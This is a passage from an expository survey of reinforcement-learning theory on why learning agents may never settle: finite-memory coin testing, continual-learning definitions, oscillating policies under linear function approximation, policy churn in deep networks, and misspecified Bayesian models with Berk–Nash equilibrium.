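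The remedy depends on randomness, since the machine needs some way to ignore most tosses without counting them. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proved that for any number of states there are problems in which every deterministic machine of that size does hardly better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) showed that for each problem a deterministic machine can catch up with some fixed number of extra bits, however large the memory already is, so randomness matters much less when memory is large.

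The bounded agents of Abel and colleagues have deterministic updates, but they can still move between states at random, as Hellman and Cover's machine does, because their actions may be random and the update may depend on the action. In an end state, such an agent could give the opposite answer one time in a hundred and leave the state only then. This would add at most 0.01 to its error.

### A clock is memory

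Berg and colleagues describe a way round the limit that Thomas Cover had already found. His machine has only four states, but its rules may depend on the time. It stores one bit for its current answer and one for whether the current run of heads or tails is still unbroken. It divides the tosses into blocks and checks alternately for a block of all heads and a block of all tails. If it finds all heads, its answer becomes the 0.6 coin, and if it finds all tails, its answer becomes the 0.4 coin. Otherwise it keeps its previous answer.

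The blocks have to grow slowly. In the example, the i-th block of each kind can be about log₂ i tosses long. If the coin is the 0.6 one, the i-th heads block is all heads with probability about i^(−0.74), and the sum of these probabilities is infinite. The i-th tails block is all tails with probability about i^(−1.32), and the sum of these is finite. With probability one, the machine therefore finds infinitely many all-heads blocks but only finitely many all-tails blocks. Once it has seen the last all-tails block and then another all-heads block, its answer stays right forever, although nobody can tell from the tosses so far whether this has happened.

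This machine avoids the dilemma because it never stops testing its answer and requires ever stronger evidence to change it. But it must track when each block ends. To do this itself, it needs a clock, and a clock that has counted t tosses takes up about log₂ t bits. Cover pointed out that the memory is finite only if something outside the machine supplies the time. Berg and colleagues exclude such machines from their survey for this reason.

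In practice, a clock needs little memory. A 64-bit clock could count a billion tosses a second for nearly 600 years. But the guarantee concerns what happens after any finite time, and a machine whose clock has run out or restarted from zero is still a machine with a fixed number of states.

The same contrast appears when the learner has to act. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, considered a gambler who knows the payout probabilities of two slot machines but not which machine has which. The gambler has a fixed number of memory states and follows rules that do not change. Berg and colleagues report that if the rules may depend on the time, two states are enough to match the long-run winnings of someone who always plays the better machine. The gambler alternates blocks of tests with longer and longer runs on the current favourite.

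A shortage of memory can also delay learning instead of preventing it. In parity learning, the learner has to find a hidden string of d bits. Each example picks out a random set of positions and reveals whether the number of ones there is odd or even. A learner with enough memory can store about d examples and solve the resulting equations. A learner with little more than d bits of memory can wait for examples that pick out a single position, but these are extremely rare. Ran Raz proved that any learner with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) examples. For a string of 1,000 bits, a learner with less than 5 kilobytes of memory needs more than a trillion examples.

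### Shrinking a step size with finitely many states

Q-learning's guarantee also relies on a kind of clock, the counter that shrinks its step sizes. For this reason, Abel and colleagues leave open whether a learner with finitely many states can have the same guarantee.

In its strict form, Hellman and Cover's result answers this question. Suppose an agent bets on each toss of the coin and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is an MDP with one situation and two actions, and the reward always reveals how the coin landed. If the agent's estimates approached the correct values with both coins, the better bet would eventually have the higher estimate, which would identify the coin. But the estimates are part of the agent state, so the agent would be a finite-state machine with zero long-run error, which Hellman and Cover proved impossible. A cleverer schedule, such as one that raises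 the step size again after a surprise, would not help, because their limit applies to every rule that uses a fixed number of states.

Such an agent faces the same dilemma as the four-state machine. If its list of step sizes ends in zero, its estimates freeze, and if they are in the wrong order at that moment, they stay that way. If the list ends in a positive number, the estimates never stop moving.

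With a constant step size α, the estimate is a weighted average in which each toss counts for 1 − α times as much as the one after it. Suppose the agent estimates the probability of heads this way, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and bets on heads whenever the estimate is above 0.5. At α = 0.1, the estimate for the 0.6 coin has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the agent makes the wrong bet roughly a fifth of the time. At α = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.035 and it makes the wrong bet about 0.2 per cent of the time. But if somebody then swapped the coins, the average estimate would cross 0.5 after about seven tosses at α = 0.1 and about 69 at α = 0.01.

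A smaller step size also needs more memory. If the agent stores its estimate in 8 bits, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart. At α = 0.001, no correction is larger than 0.001, so rounding to the nearest value erases every correction. The estimate stays where it started, and the agent has settled without learning anything.

### Learning forever in a world that does not change

In the coin problem, an agent that never settles is only doing the best it can with limited memory. In other problems, continual change is an advantage, even if the environment's rules always stay the same.

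Suppose a robot alternates between two floors, passing 1,000 doors on each before it switches. On one floor, 90 per cent of the doors are open, and on the other 10 per cent are. The robot has to predict whether the next door will be open, but it can't sense which floor it is on and has room for only one estimate. If its step sizes shrink towards zero, the estimate approaches 0.5 and the robot is right about half the time. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate follows the current floor. The robot is mostly wrong for about seven doors after each switch, but overall it is right more than 89 per cent of the time.

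Following a changing target in this way is called tracking. The building itself never changes, and a robot with enough memory to count doors could learn the whole pattern and then use one fixed rule forever. But to the robot with a single estimate, the building appears to keep changing. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) describes a general version of this idea, the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, the real world is so much more complex than anything an agent can represent that it appears to the agent to change unpredictably.

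The robot example shows how this can happen, but not how often it does. An agent that can represent everything relevant to its task, such as a cleaning robot in a two-state MDP, does not need to track anything. For an agent that can't, whether a bigger memory would remove the need to track depends on how much structure is left to find. A counter would be enough in the building, but the hypothesis implies that no feasible memory would be enough in the real world.

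Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, treat finite memory and the ability to keep adapting as joint requirements for any agent that learns continually. They show that two standard ways of measuring risk cannot meet both. Measuring risk up to a fixed date ignores everything after it, and extending the date to infinity makes the measure require infinite memory to compute. Rojas and Lee measure adaptability, or plasticity, by how much information flows from an agent's observations to its actions. By this measure, an agent can have positive plasticity forever even after it has stopped learning. An example is a robot that always cleans when its battery is full and docks when the battery is low, because its actions still depend on its latest battery reading.

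### What it means never to stop learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues describe learning as switching between fixed ways of behaving. A designer first chooses a set of these, the basis. For a neural network, the basis could contain one member for every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule then selects a member after each history. The basis *generates* an agent if some learning rule reproduces the agent's action probabilities in every history that can occur. An agent λ sometimes *reaches* the basis Λ_B if there is a possible history h after which it acts like a single member forever:

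$$\exists h\ \ \exists \lambda_B\in\Lambda_B\ \ \forall h'\quad \lambda(hh')=\lambda_B(hh')$$

where h′ ranges over the possible continuations of h. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates but that never reaches it. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are of this kind. For the robot in the building, a natural basis has two members, "always predict open" and "always predict closed". Neither is right more than half the time, so the robot has to keep switching.

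Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small experiment. A Q-learner moves around a grid whose walls and rewards come from one of ten MDPs. The MDP changes with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent sees only its position, not which MDP is active. Over 250 runs, an agent with a constant step size of 0.1 earned a higher average reward than one that reduced its step size to zero. They call this unsurprising, and it follows almost directly from the set-up. The experiment shows that the definition fits a case where everyone would expect continued learning to help, but not how common such cases are.

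The word "sometimes" makes the definition oddly strict. Suppose a robot keeps learning unless somebody presses a switch that freezes its weights. If somebody could press it, there is a possible history in which the robot stops learning, so it isn't a continual learning agent, even if nobody ever presses the switch. The probabilistic variants of the definition would avoid this.

The choice of basis is a bigger problem. They prove that, except in trivial cases, a problem that counts as continual reinforcement learning with one basis stops counting as such with another. For example, if the basis includes the rule "keep a running estimate with step size 0.1 and predict accordingly", the robot in the building follows that rule from the first door and never switches. With that basis the robot never starts learning, although the same behaviour can count as learning that never stops with a different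 basis.

Abel and colleagues reply that any definition of learning or convergence probably has to refer to something arbitrary, and that in practice the choice isn't really free. Designers get a basis by choosing an architecture that fits their hardware and a learning rule that searches through its weights. That is a good answer for a designer, but it is less helpful to someone who has to judge whether a finished agent will go on changing, because even after its weights stop changing, an agent's behaviour may still change with what it stores elsewhere, as in language-model agents that keep notes.

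The definition also differs from limiting size, by which every agent with finitely many states eventually converges. If the robot in the building stores its estimate in 16 bits, it has converged by that standard, but with the two-member basis it never stops learning. Abel and colleagues state that whether a given agent stops learning, by reaching a given basis, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Their result covers arbitrary agents and environments, so it doesn't rule out checking a small agent in a small environment whose rules are known.

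### Judging an agent without a final policy

If the best agents never settle, it makes little sense to judge them by the policy they end up with. Bowling and Elelimy argue that four habits of the field get in the way of studying such agents: modelling environments as MDPs, treating a finished policy or value function as the goal, scoring agents by their expected total reward, and testing them in environments that repeatedly restart. These habits reinforce each other. For example, searching for the optimal policy makes sense only in an environment that has one, which encourages researchers to choose such environments. The real world never restarts, and an agent there trains on all its past experience and is tested on all its future experience.

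Bowling and Elelimy would instead judge an agent by whether it would have done better, in the situations it actually encountered, with some systematic change to its policy. For a change φ, they define the average regret over T steps as

$$\rho_T(\varphi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V_t^{\varphi}-V_t\bigr)$$

Here V_t is the discounted reward the agent can expect over a fixed number of steps from time t, and V_t^φ is what it could expect if it applied φ from then on. The agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of changes if its regret for each of them approaches zero or less in every environment. In the simplest set, each change replaces whatever the agent is doing with one fixed policy. Bowling and Elelimy say that an agent must keep learning to meet even this standard without any assumptions about the environment.

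The standard depends on which changes are in the set, just as the definition of continual learning depends on the basis. In the building with two floors, a robot that always predicts an open door has no regret compared with any fixed prediction, because every fixed prediction is right half the time. It would have large regret in a building where most doors are closed, so it fails the standard overall. But the standard doesn't distinguish it from the tracking robot in the two-floor building, where tracking is useful.

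Bowling and Elelimy concede that regret cannot be used to rank agents, because different agents get into different situations. This is a serious limitation for safety. If a robot falls down a stairwell on its first day and can earn nothing from then on, its average regret approaches zero, because no change of policy would help it in any later situation.

An agent with finitely many states can't fully meet the standard either. In the betting problem, choosing the wrong side loses 0.2 per toss on average. Averaged over the two coins, a four-state agent is on the wrong side at least 22.9% of the time, so it does worse than the better fixed bet by at least 0.046 per toss forever. This does not contradict Bowling and Elelimy, because the learning rules they consider may depend on the entire history. More memory brings a bounded agent closer to their standard.

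### Networks that stop changing too soon

A neural network may also stop changing because it has lost the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Rojas and Lee include studies of it in the work on continual reinforcement learning.

One way this can happen involves a common type of network unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns zero whenever the sum is negative. If an unlucky series of corrections makes the sum clearly negative for every input the unit receives, it always returns zero. Slight changes to its weights then have no effect on its output, so the usual training method, which relies on such effects, leaves the weights unchanged. If this happens to enough units, the network's policy can stop changing long before it performs well.

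To an observer, such a network looks the same as one that has found a good policy and has nothing left to correct. Changing the task would show whether the network can still learn, but a network that learned well and then had its step size reduced to zero would also fail this test. It is more informative to compare the network with a fresh copy trained from the start on the current task. If the copy ends up doing clearly better, the old network had settled on a worse policy than it could have learned.

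## Approximate value functions and policies that oscillate

An agent that cannot store a separate value for every situation can keep changing its policy forever, even in an MDP whose rules stay the same. Such an agent computes its values from a limited set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which many situations share. In linear function approximation, the simplest version, the designer describes each pair of situation and action by a few numbers called features, and the estimated value is a weighted sum of them. Correcting an estimate after one experience therefore also changes the estimates for other situations with similar features. A robot with a camera needs this sharing to learn anything about images it has not seen before, but with sharing, the classical proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

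### How shared weights break the proof

The proof relies on each correction moving one table entry towards a target that is, on average, less wrong than the worst entry. Suppose an agent has a single weight w instead of a table. It passes from one situation to a second, where the episode ends. It has only one action and every reward is 0, so both correct values are 0. The agent estimates the value of the first situation as w and the second as 2w.

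If w is 1, the worst error is 2, in the final situation. At γ = 0.9, the target for the starting situation is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is less wrong than the worst estimate, as the proof requires. But to raise the estimate for the starting situation to 1.8, the agent must set w to 1.8, which also raises the estimate for the final situation, and with it the worst error, from 2 to 3.6.

If the agent learns only from the starting situation, each correction multiplies w by 1 + 0.8α, where α is the step size, so w grows without limit for any positive α. If it also learns from the final situation equally often, the corrections there multiply w by 1 − 4α, which outweighs the growth when α is small. So whether the values diverge can depend on which situations the agent learns from.

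A large step size can also make values diverge. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives an example with one situation, one action and no reward, in which the estimated value is ten times the weight. At γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, each update multiplies the weight by −4, while any step size below 0.2 would shrink it. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (Kim and Laber, 2026) proposes an update that automatically reduces the step size when the features are large. In Lee and Lim's example, this update would multiply the weight by about 0.90 instead of −4.

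In these examples the values diverge even though the agent has only one action and so cannot change its policy. A policy can also oscillate forever while the values stay within narrow limits.

### A robot that keeps changing direction

Young and Sutton (2020) constructed a very small example of such an oscillation in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. In this retelling, a robot starts at a junction and goes left or right. Either way, it passes through two rooms, and then the episode ends. On the left, it earns −1 for leaving the first room and +1 for leaving the second, a total of 0. On the right, it earns −1 and then +3, a total of 2. Rewards are not discounted.

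The robot stores one value for blue rooms and one for red rooms. The left path goes through a blue room and then a red one, and the right path has the colours in the reverse order. At the junction, the robot compares the two values and enters the room whose colour has the higher value.

| | After always going left | After always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a blue room | 0 | 3 |
| Value of a red room | 1 | 2 |
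| Direction that looks better | right | left |

Suppose the robot has always gone left, so it has seen only the rooms on the left and fitted its values to them. From the blue room it goes on to earn −1 + 1 = 0, and from the red room it earns 1. At the junction, the right-hand corridor leads to a red room, so the robot now prefers to go right. Now it sees only the rooms on the right, where it goes on to earn 2 from the red room and 3 from the blue room. After it fits its values to these rewards, the blue room on the left looks better, so the robot goes left again and the cycle repeats.

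The robot's value estimates are exactly correct for the rooms it visits under its current policy and wrong only for the others. But whether it changes direction depends on its estimates for the rooms it doesn't visit.

The robot can oscillate even if it doesn't finish evaluating one policy before trying another. Suppose that after every trip it corrects each value by a fraction α of the error and then chooses a direction again. Once both values are near 1.5, a trip to the right raises the blue value by about 1.5α and the red value by about 0.5α, so left looks better. A trip to the left lowers them by the same amounts, so right looks better. If α shrinks over time, both values converge to 1.5, but the robot never settles on a direction. A test showing that it goes right may be out of date after one more trip.

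A robot with two equally good chargers can also switch between them forever, but it loses nothing. At the junction, the values are tied only because the robot has averaged over rooms that are worth different amounts. One direction actually earns 2 more than the other, and the robot receives an average of 1 per trip instead of 2.

Geoffrey Gordon first reported this behaviour in 1996, for the algorithm Sarsa. Sarsa works like Q-learning, except that its target uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the value of the best action. According to *Does DQN Learn?* (2022), both the policy and the value estimates keep changing in Gordon's example. Researchers call this chattering.

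### Settling on the worst policy

Young and Sutton also show that an agent can settle on the worse of two directions. If the rewards on the left come in the opposite order, +1 and then −1, the totals are still 0 for going left and 2 for going right. The robot values blue rooms at 0 and red rooms at −1 after always going left, and values them at 3 and 2 after always going right. Blue rooms are valued 1 higher in both cases, so the robot settles on going left.

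If the rewards on the right also change places, the robot can settle on either of two policies. It ends up on the right if it starts by going right more than a quarter of the time, and otherwise on the left.

In Young and Sutton's experiments, a neural network with enough weights largely avoided these failures. They gave DQN similar problems in which each room had its own range of sensor readings. With four hidden units, the network eventually performed well on all three problems. A network with only two could not accurately represent the rooms on both sides. In the problem designed to cause oscillation, its values for going left and right became nearly equal and the policy kept switching. In the worst-case problem, 23 of the 30 runs settled on the worse direction and the other seven ended in oscillation. But in the problem with two possible resting points, every run eventually found the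 better one, so small networks do not always reproduce the simple example.

Young and Sutton concede that many popular test problems are small relative to the agents. An Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a modern agent's network could take up more than 4,000 kilobytes. They expect the case where the problem is large relative to the agent to matter as agents work in larger worlds.

### Convergence to a region

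Gordon later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), that the weights of one form of Sarsa converge with probability one to a bounded region. In this form, the agent changes its policy only between episodes and takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a fixed share of random exploration. The proof requires linear approximation and step sizes that satisfy the same two conditions on their sums as in Q-learning.

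The proof starts with an agent that never changes its policy. On average, its corrections pull the weights towards one point. Another policy would pull them towards a different point, but a finite MDP has only finitely many greedy policies, so there are only finitely many such points. There is therefore a ball large enough that, from anywhere outside it, every policy's corrections point back towards it on average. So the weights cannot go to infinity, even if the agent keeps changing policies. For the robot at the junction, the point is 0 for blue and 1 for red if it goes left, and 3 for blue and 2 for red if it goes right.

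Gordon warns that the bound is too loose to give much reason to believe the values are useful approximations. He adds that in practice, often only a few policies are ever greedy after some initial exploration, in which case one could prove a much tighter bound. Having only a few such policies would also help a tester, who could examine each of them instead of only the current one.

*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) extends this kind of result to an agent that may change its policy at every step. It assumes that the weights are pulled back whenever they leave a ball of a chosen size, and that the policy changes continuously with the weights, however steeply. If the rewards are not too large, the weights then approach a region much smaller than the ball.

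Q-learning is harder to keep stable because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually does. Researchers long believed that linear Q-learning needed a modified algorithm or strong assumptions to avoid divergence. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the right exploration policy is enough to keep its weights bounded. Usually, as the weights grow, so do the differences between the estimated values, and the agent becomes greedier. It then relies more on its own errors, which can make the weights grow further. Once the weights are large, Meyn's policy divides the estimated values by the size of the weights before turning those values into action probabilities, so growth in the weights alone no longer makes the agent greedier.

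Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, showed how quickly the average squared size of the weights falls to a bounded level under such a policy. Their theorem assumes a finite MDP in which random behaviour can lead from any state to any other, a small enough exploration rate, and a policy that otherwise favours high-valued actions strongly enough. In *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they proved that if no feature is redundant, the weights themselves approach a bounded set with probability one, and showed how fast.

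These results advance a problem that had been open for decades, but they are weaker than the theorem for tables. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a similar exploration policy, Q-learning with a table still converges to the optimal values. With linear approximation, the weights may keep moving inside the bounded set, and the set may include weights that rank the same two actions in opposite orders, so the agent's preferred action may keep changing. According to Liu and colleagues, convergence to a single point generally requires strong assumptions or changes to the algorithm.

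Kim and Laber's convergence theorem for Q-learning relies on such assumptions. The agent must gather its data with one fixed policy, so its value estimates don't affect which data it collects. The data must also cover the features of greedy actions well enough, whatever the current weights are. Under these conditions, the weights converge to a point if the step sizes shrink, and come close to it if the step size is constant. Liu and colleagues object that conditions like the one on coverage essentially require the policy to be arbitrarily close to optimal already.

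Lee and Lim treat linear Q-learning as a switch between a finite number of transformations of the error. At each weight update, the actions that currently look best determine which transformation applies. If even the worst sequence of transformations shrinks the error in the long run, the averaged form of linear Q-learning converges to a unique point. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the agent may never produce the worst sequence. The condition also fails if there is no point at which the weights could rest, or if there are several, and in general there may be none or several.

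### Smoother policies

*Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) traces chattering to the jump in behaviour that a tiny change in values can cause. When the blue value passes the red one, the robot at the junction goes from always turning right to always turning left. A softmax policy removes the jump by making the probability of an action depend continuously on its value. For the robot, with a temperature τ that controls how random its choice is,

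$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\text{blue}-\text{red})/\tau}}$$

A policy that goes right with probability ρ gives a blue value of 3ρ and a red value of 1 + ρ. If ρ is ½, both values are 1.5 and the softmax policy again goes right half the time, so the robot now has a policy it can settle on. Farias and Van Roy proved in 2000 that continuity guarantees such a policy in general, though there may be more than one.

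An agent may never reach a resting point, even when one exists. Suppose the robot starts by always going right and fully re-evaluates each policy before changing it. At a temperature of τ = 1, the probability that it goes right changes to 0.27, then 0.61, then 0.44, and approaches ½. At τ = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.00005, returns to 0.99995, and keeps oscillating. In this example, the robot is guaranteed to settle only if τ is above 0.5.

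Francisco Melo and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2008, for Sarsa with linear approximation and a policy that changes at every step. The weights converge to a single point if the action probabilities change slowly enough as the weights change. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the policy has to be very smooth and the safeguard limits the size of the weights, the agent may have to act almost at random. For example, with two actions, 10 per cent random exploration, values that differ by at most 1 and a temperature of 10, the agent takes the action with the higher estimated value at most about 52 per cent of the time.

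A less smooth policy may still converge in practice if the agent changes its values slowly. With small enough corrections, the robot at the junction would approach a probability of ½ even at τ = 0.1, because its policy would change before its values overshot. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) reports experiments in which Sarsa's chattering eventually stopped with decreasing step sizes, even at a temperature of 0.01, which makes the policy very steep. These experiments do not contradict Gordon's example, in which the greedy choice jumps.

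Smoothing doesn't solve the underlying problem, however. At its resting point, the robot chooses its direction by coin toss on every trip and earns an average of 1, the same as when it alternated. Its policy has settled in the full sense, but it still takes the worse direction half the time. If that direction were also dangerous, a single safe trip would be poor evidence that the next would be safe.

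### Merging situations without losing the guarantee

The robot's trouble comes from giving one value to rooms that are worth 0 and 3. In 2018 Sultan Majeed and Marcus Hutter showed that Q-learning can still converge to the correct values when an agent merges situations if, for each action, all the histories it treats as one state have the same optimal value. The usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still apply. Matching values are also necessary, since one table entry cannot equal two different correct values.

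The merged situations need not be alike in any other way, so the environment need not be an MDP from the agent's point of view. Suppose a robot has forgotten which of two corridors it entered. One leads to a charger with a green light and the other to an equally good charger with a yellow light. The robot's next observation depends on which corridor it entered, which it has forgotten, but the value of continuing is the same in both, so one value entry is enough for both.

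Exact equality is a strong requirement in a complex environment, so *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Shi Dong, Benjamin Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou, 2022) allows approximate equality. Its agent updates its state from each new observation and uses a form of Q-learning that starts with optimistic values to encourage exploration. However complex the environment is, the time the agent needs to approach its long-run performance grows only polynomially with the agent's number of states and with the time needed to evaluate the best policy it can represent. In the long run, its average loss per step is at most a constant times the distortion.

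Distortion here is roughly the largest difference between the optimal values of the same action in two histories that the agent treats as one state. Abel and colleagues use a related definition that instead compares the agent's own expected performance on two visits to a state.

The distortion term is a loss that further experience may never remove. Suppose the cleaning robot cannot read its battery and has only one state. The correct value of cleaning is 2 higher on a full battery than on a low one, and docking is worth the same on both, so the distortion is 2. If the robot cleans with a fixed probability p, it earns p(1 − p) per step on average, which is at most 0.25, at p = ½. A robot that can read its battery earns about 0.67, so the one that cannot loses at least about 0.42 per step, however long it learns. The guarantee allows a loss of 2 per step times a constant, which is too loose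 to be useful here, because even a robot that always docks loses only 0.67.

The bound is more useful when the merged situations are nearly equivalent, but small differences add up over long horizons. If one of two merged situations permanently yields 0.01 more reward per step, their values differ by 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.999. Finer distinctions reduce the distortion but require more agent states and therefore more time to learn. A policy can also satisfy a performance bound without settling.

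### Policy churn in deep networks

The examples so far are small enough to follow by hand, but *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured how quickly policies changed in deep reinforcement learning. It studied two agents related to DQN, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games. In a typical run of DQN, a single update of the network's weights changed the greedy action in about 10 per cent of all states. The paper describes this rate as orders of magnitude higher than one might have expected, and calls the change "churn" because most of it may be unnecessary.

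The games take up far less memory than the agents' networks, so a large network does not by itself prevent the policy from changing. But churn is weaker evidence of a lasting problem than the oscillation at the junction. The networks were still learning, and when two actions have nearly the same value, switching between them may make almost no difference to the reward. Some of the churn was also useful, since the paper finds that it contributes significantly to exploration. Churn stops when the weights stop changing, so it concerns agents that are in training or that continue to learn in use. A test of one version of such an agent may not apply to the next, even if they are only one update apart.

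*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains how churn can sustain itself. A network usually learns from a small batch of experiences at a time, but its weights are shared across states, so each update also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. Unintended changes in the values then alter the policy, which in turn alters the values the network learns next. The paper proposes penalizing updates that change the network's outputs on a separate batch of states. This reduces churn and improves learning but does not guarantee that the policy will settle, because small changes can still accumulate over many updates.

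## Wrong models: beliefs and actions that never settle

An agent can also keep explicit hypotheses about what produces its observations, and act on the most likely ones. If none of these hypotheses describes the true environment, the agent's model is misspecified, and its beliefs and actions may never settle, even if its memory and arithmetic are perfect.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that any agent inside the world it reasons about has this problem, because it is smaller than the world and cannot store an exact description of it. The description would also have to include the agent, so the agent would need a model of itself as big as itself. It might store a few short laws that generate the whole world, but it could not work out most of their consequences, which would leave it with what Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty. Learning theorists usually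 assume realizability, meaning that the agent gives the true environment at least some probability from the start. To meet this assumption, a cleaning robot in a building full of people would need a hypothesis that correctly describes both the people and its battery.

### What Bayesian updating guarantees

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to one. In the earlier problem of telling a 0.6 coin from a 0.4 coin, each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, the 0.6 coin typically shows about 20 more heads than tails, so the odds are about 3,300 to one.

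The general result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis fits. For a coin whose true probability of heads is p and a hypothesis that it is q, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the average evidence per toss, in bits, in favour of the truth over the hypothesis. It is zero only if q equals p. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a modern version of a theorem Robert Berk proved in 1966. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the prior gives some probability to every part of the hypothesis set, and that some continuity conditions hold. Under these assumptions, the agent's probability for any group of hypotheses that fit clearly worse than the best shrinks exponentially. If the truth is in the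 set, the agent's beliefs therefore converge to it.

If none of an agent's hypotheses is true but one fits the data better than all the others, the agent's beliefs converge to that one. For example, an agent that watches a fair coin and considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as probabilities of heads becomes certain of 0.6, although the true value is 0.5.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

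Berk also showed what can happen when two hypotheses fit equally well. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only the possibilities that heads has probability 1/3 and that it has probability 2/3. Each head doubles the odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them. If the agent starts with even odds, then after H heads and T tails

$$\frac{P(\text{2/3}\mid\text{flips})}{P(\text{1/3}\mid\text{flips})}=2^{\,H-T}$$

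The base-2 logarithm of the odds is H − T, which rises or falls by one with equal probability at every flip. This is a symmetric random walk, and with probability one it visits every integer infinitely often. At +10, the odds are 1,024 to one and the agent is more than 99.9 per cent sure of 2/3, and at −10 it is just as sure of 1/3. So the agent becomes almost certain of each hypothesis infinitely often, and any policy that depends on which one is more probable never stops changing.

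More evidence makes the agent more confident but no more accurate, because H − T tends to move further from zero as the flips accumulate. After 10,000 flips, the agent has a 93 per cent chance of being more than 99.9 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses. After a million flips, the chance is over 99 per cent.

The changes also become hard to observe. Half the time, the walk takes more than about 880 flips to get from +10 to −10, and the average time is infinite. The share of time each hypothesis leads doesn't settle either. In about 41 per cent of long runs, one of the two leads at least nine-tenths of the time. The agent could therefore seem settled to a tester for thousands of flips, like the four-state machine in the earlier coin problem.

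An agent with finite memory would have to cap its count, for example at 20 in either direction. It would still switch between the two hypotheses forever, but the share of time it spent on each would approach one half.

Demski and Garrabrant list endless oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and mistaken conclusions about causes. They also note that even then, a Bayesian agent's predictions are never much worse in total than those of any hypothesis in its set. If the agent gave a hypothesis a prior probability of ½, it does at most one bit worse than that hypothesis over its entire life. But this guarantee is little help if every hypothesis is bad. Both of the agent's hypotheses do 0.085 bits per flip worse than always predicting ½, so in the long run the agent does too.

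The oscillation needs an exact tie, however. If the probability of heads were 0.51, the walk would drift upwards and the agent would eventually become permanently sure of 2/3. A tie is an unlikely coincidence in this example because the agent's actions don't affect the coin. When an agent's actions do affect its evidence, its own behaviour can keep bringing it back to a tie.

### A seller who keeps changing the price

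In *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, Nyarko (1991) studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. In a version with numbers from Esponda and Pouzo, the seller charges either 2 or 10 and always picks the price with the higher expected revenue. Average sales are 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so the average revenues are 68 and 20. The seller assumes average sales are α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The correct values are α = 42 and β = 4, both outside the seller's ranges.

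Suppose the seller has charged 2 for a long time. The best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price, which gives the correct sales of 34 at that price. But it predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price to 10. If the seller charges 10 for long enough, the lines that correctly give sales of 2 at that price predict sales between 26.8 and 30 at a price of 2. The predicted revenue at 2 is then at least 53.6, compared with 20 at the current price, so the seller goes back to 2.

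Each price produces evidence in favour of the other, so the seller never settles. Unlike in the fair coin example, small changes to the numbers don't alter this result, because neither comparison is close. Nyarko also showed that a seller with a correctly specified model settles on the best price.

The cycle costs this seller little. In the long run, the seller charges 10 only one time in 36 and earns an average of 66.7, about 2 per cent less than it could. But a rare action can still do serious harm, and a robot that did something dangerous one time in 36 would be far more worrying.

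### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The one-in-36 mixture is an example of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced to describe where learning with a wrong model can come to rest. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a, and let K(θ, a) be the divergence between the true outcomes of action a and those that hypothesis θ predicts. The hypotheses that best fit the data this behaviour generates are

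$$\Theta(\sigma)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\,K(\theta,a)$$

The mixture σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every action in it has the highest expected payoff under the same belief, and that belief gives weight only to hypotheses in Θ(σ). The agent's behaviour determines which hypotheses fit best, and believing those hypotheses justifies the behaviour.

When the seller charges 10 one time in 36, the best-fitting line has α = 40 and β = 10/3. It predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price, so the seller believes both are optimal. No single price is an equilibrium, because always charging either one leads the seller to believe the other would earn more.

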